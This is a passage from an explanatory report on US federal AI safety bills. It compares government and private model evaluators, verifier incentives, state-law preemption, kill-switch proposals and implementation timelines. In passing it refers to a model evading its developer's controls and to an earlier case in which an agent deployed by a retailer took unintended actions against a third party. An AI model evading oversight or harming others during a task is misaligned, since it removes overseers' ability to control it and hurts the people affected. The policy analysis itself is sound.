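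SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would clearly have been a third party, but the retailer might not have been, because it was using the agent itself. A company able to sue under this rule could seek the scoring code through pretrial discovery, even if the evaluators had never asked for it.

MONITOR would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give them a strong incentive to show a verifier their training environments. That incentive would weaken after release unless the regulator could also withdraw its approval. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Under that approach, private verifiers might work much like SAFE's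 government evaluators.

Private verifiers could have trouble investigating their own mistakes. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer did not make. A verifier might therefore prefer to blame the retailer's instruction for a failure that it should have foreseen in training. The department could reduce this risk by assigning the investigation to a different verifier, which the bill's wording seems to allow.

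Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which supports the bill, said verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. Their licenses would give them a reason to be careful, but the bill would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophic risks in the models they assessed, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, notes that private assessors would have to build their industry from scratch. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that a requirement to assess every model before release would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up.

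Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a safety board in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A board modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could suit the database case better than either kind of evaluator, because its job would be to find causes. It would need powers like the NTSB's to make companies preserve evidence and to take custody of it.

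### What developers, safety groups and opponents want

Anthropic has given lawmakers its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above the thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

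In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. The second criticism depends on how far existing export law lets the government control models, which is unsettled. The July FRONTIER Act would also have narrowed the government's options, by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

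In September, a coalition of safety and consumer groups, including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Senate leaders in a letter for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws (ARI, 2026). SAFE comes closest to meeting these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place but has no binding federal safety standards. The coalition did not ask for investigators to get access to weights or training records after an incident.

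The dispute over earlier drafts was largely about state laws. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. The July version was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but preserved their general laws, so California could still have brought its unfair competition case against OpenAI.

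Opponents of AI regulation have tried hardest to displace state laws. Bullock writes that the White House spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws, until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have combined both sides' demands by creating a duty of care for AI companies and overriding state laws. Licensing will probably meet more resistance, because President Trump's June order expressly declined to authorize it. But Hashim and colleagues argue that MONITOR would in effect formalize what his administration already does.

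### Status and starting dates

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would evaluate models | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Private auditors and verifiers | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Private verifiers | Released without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Private verifiers | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
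| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators | Discussion draft released on December 2 |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing program | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

Other bills would control models without helping anyone investigate them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

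None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

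A new law would also take time to produce evidence. If Trump signed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, the department would have until late August to open its reporting channel and write its licensing rules. Large developers would need their first audits by March 2028. If the department licensed the first verifier in December 2027, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one. The first regular report might then not arrive until mid-2029.

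Under SAFE, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months, which would be September 2028 assuming the same signing date. Hashim and colleagues call the delay SAFE's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. The delay would also let a developer retire several generations of models and delete their checkpoints before the first government evaluator arrived.
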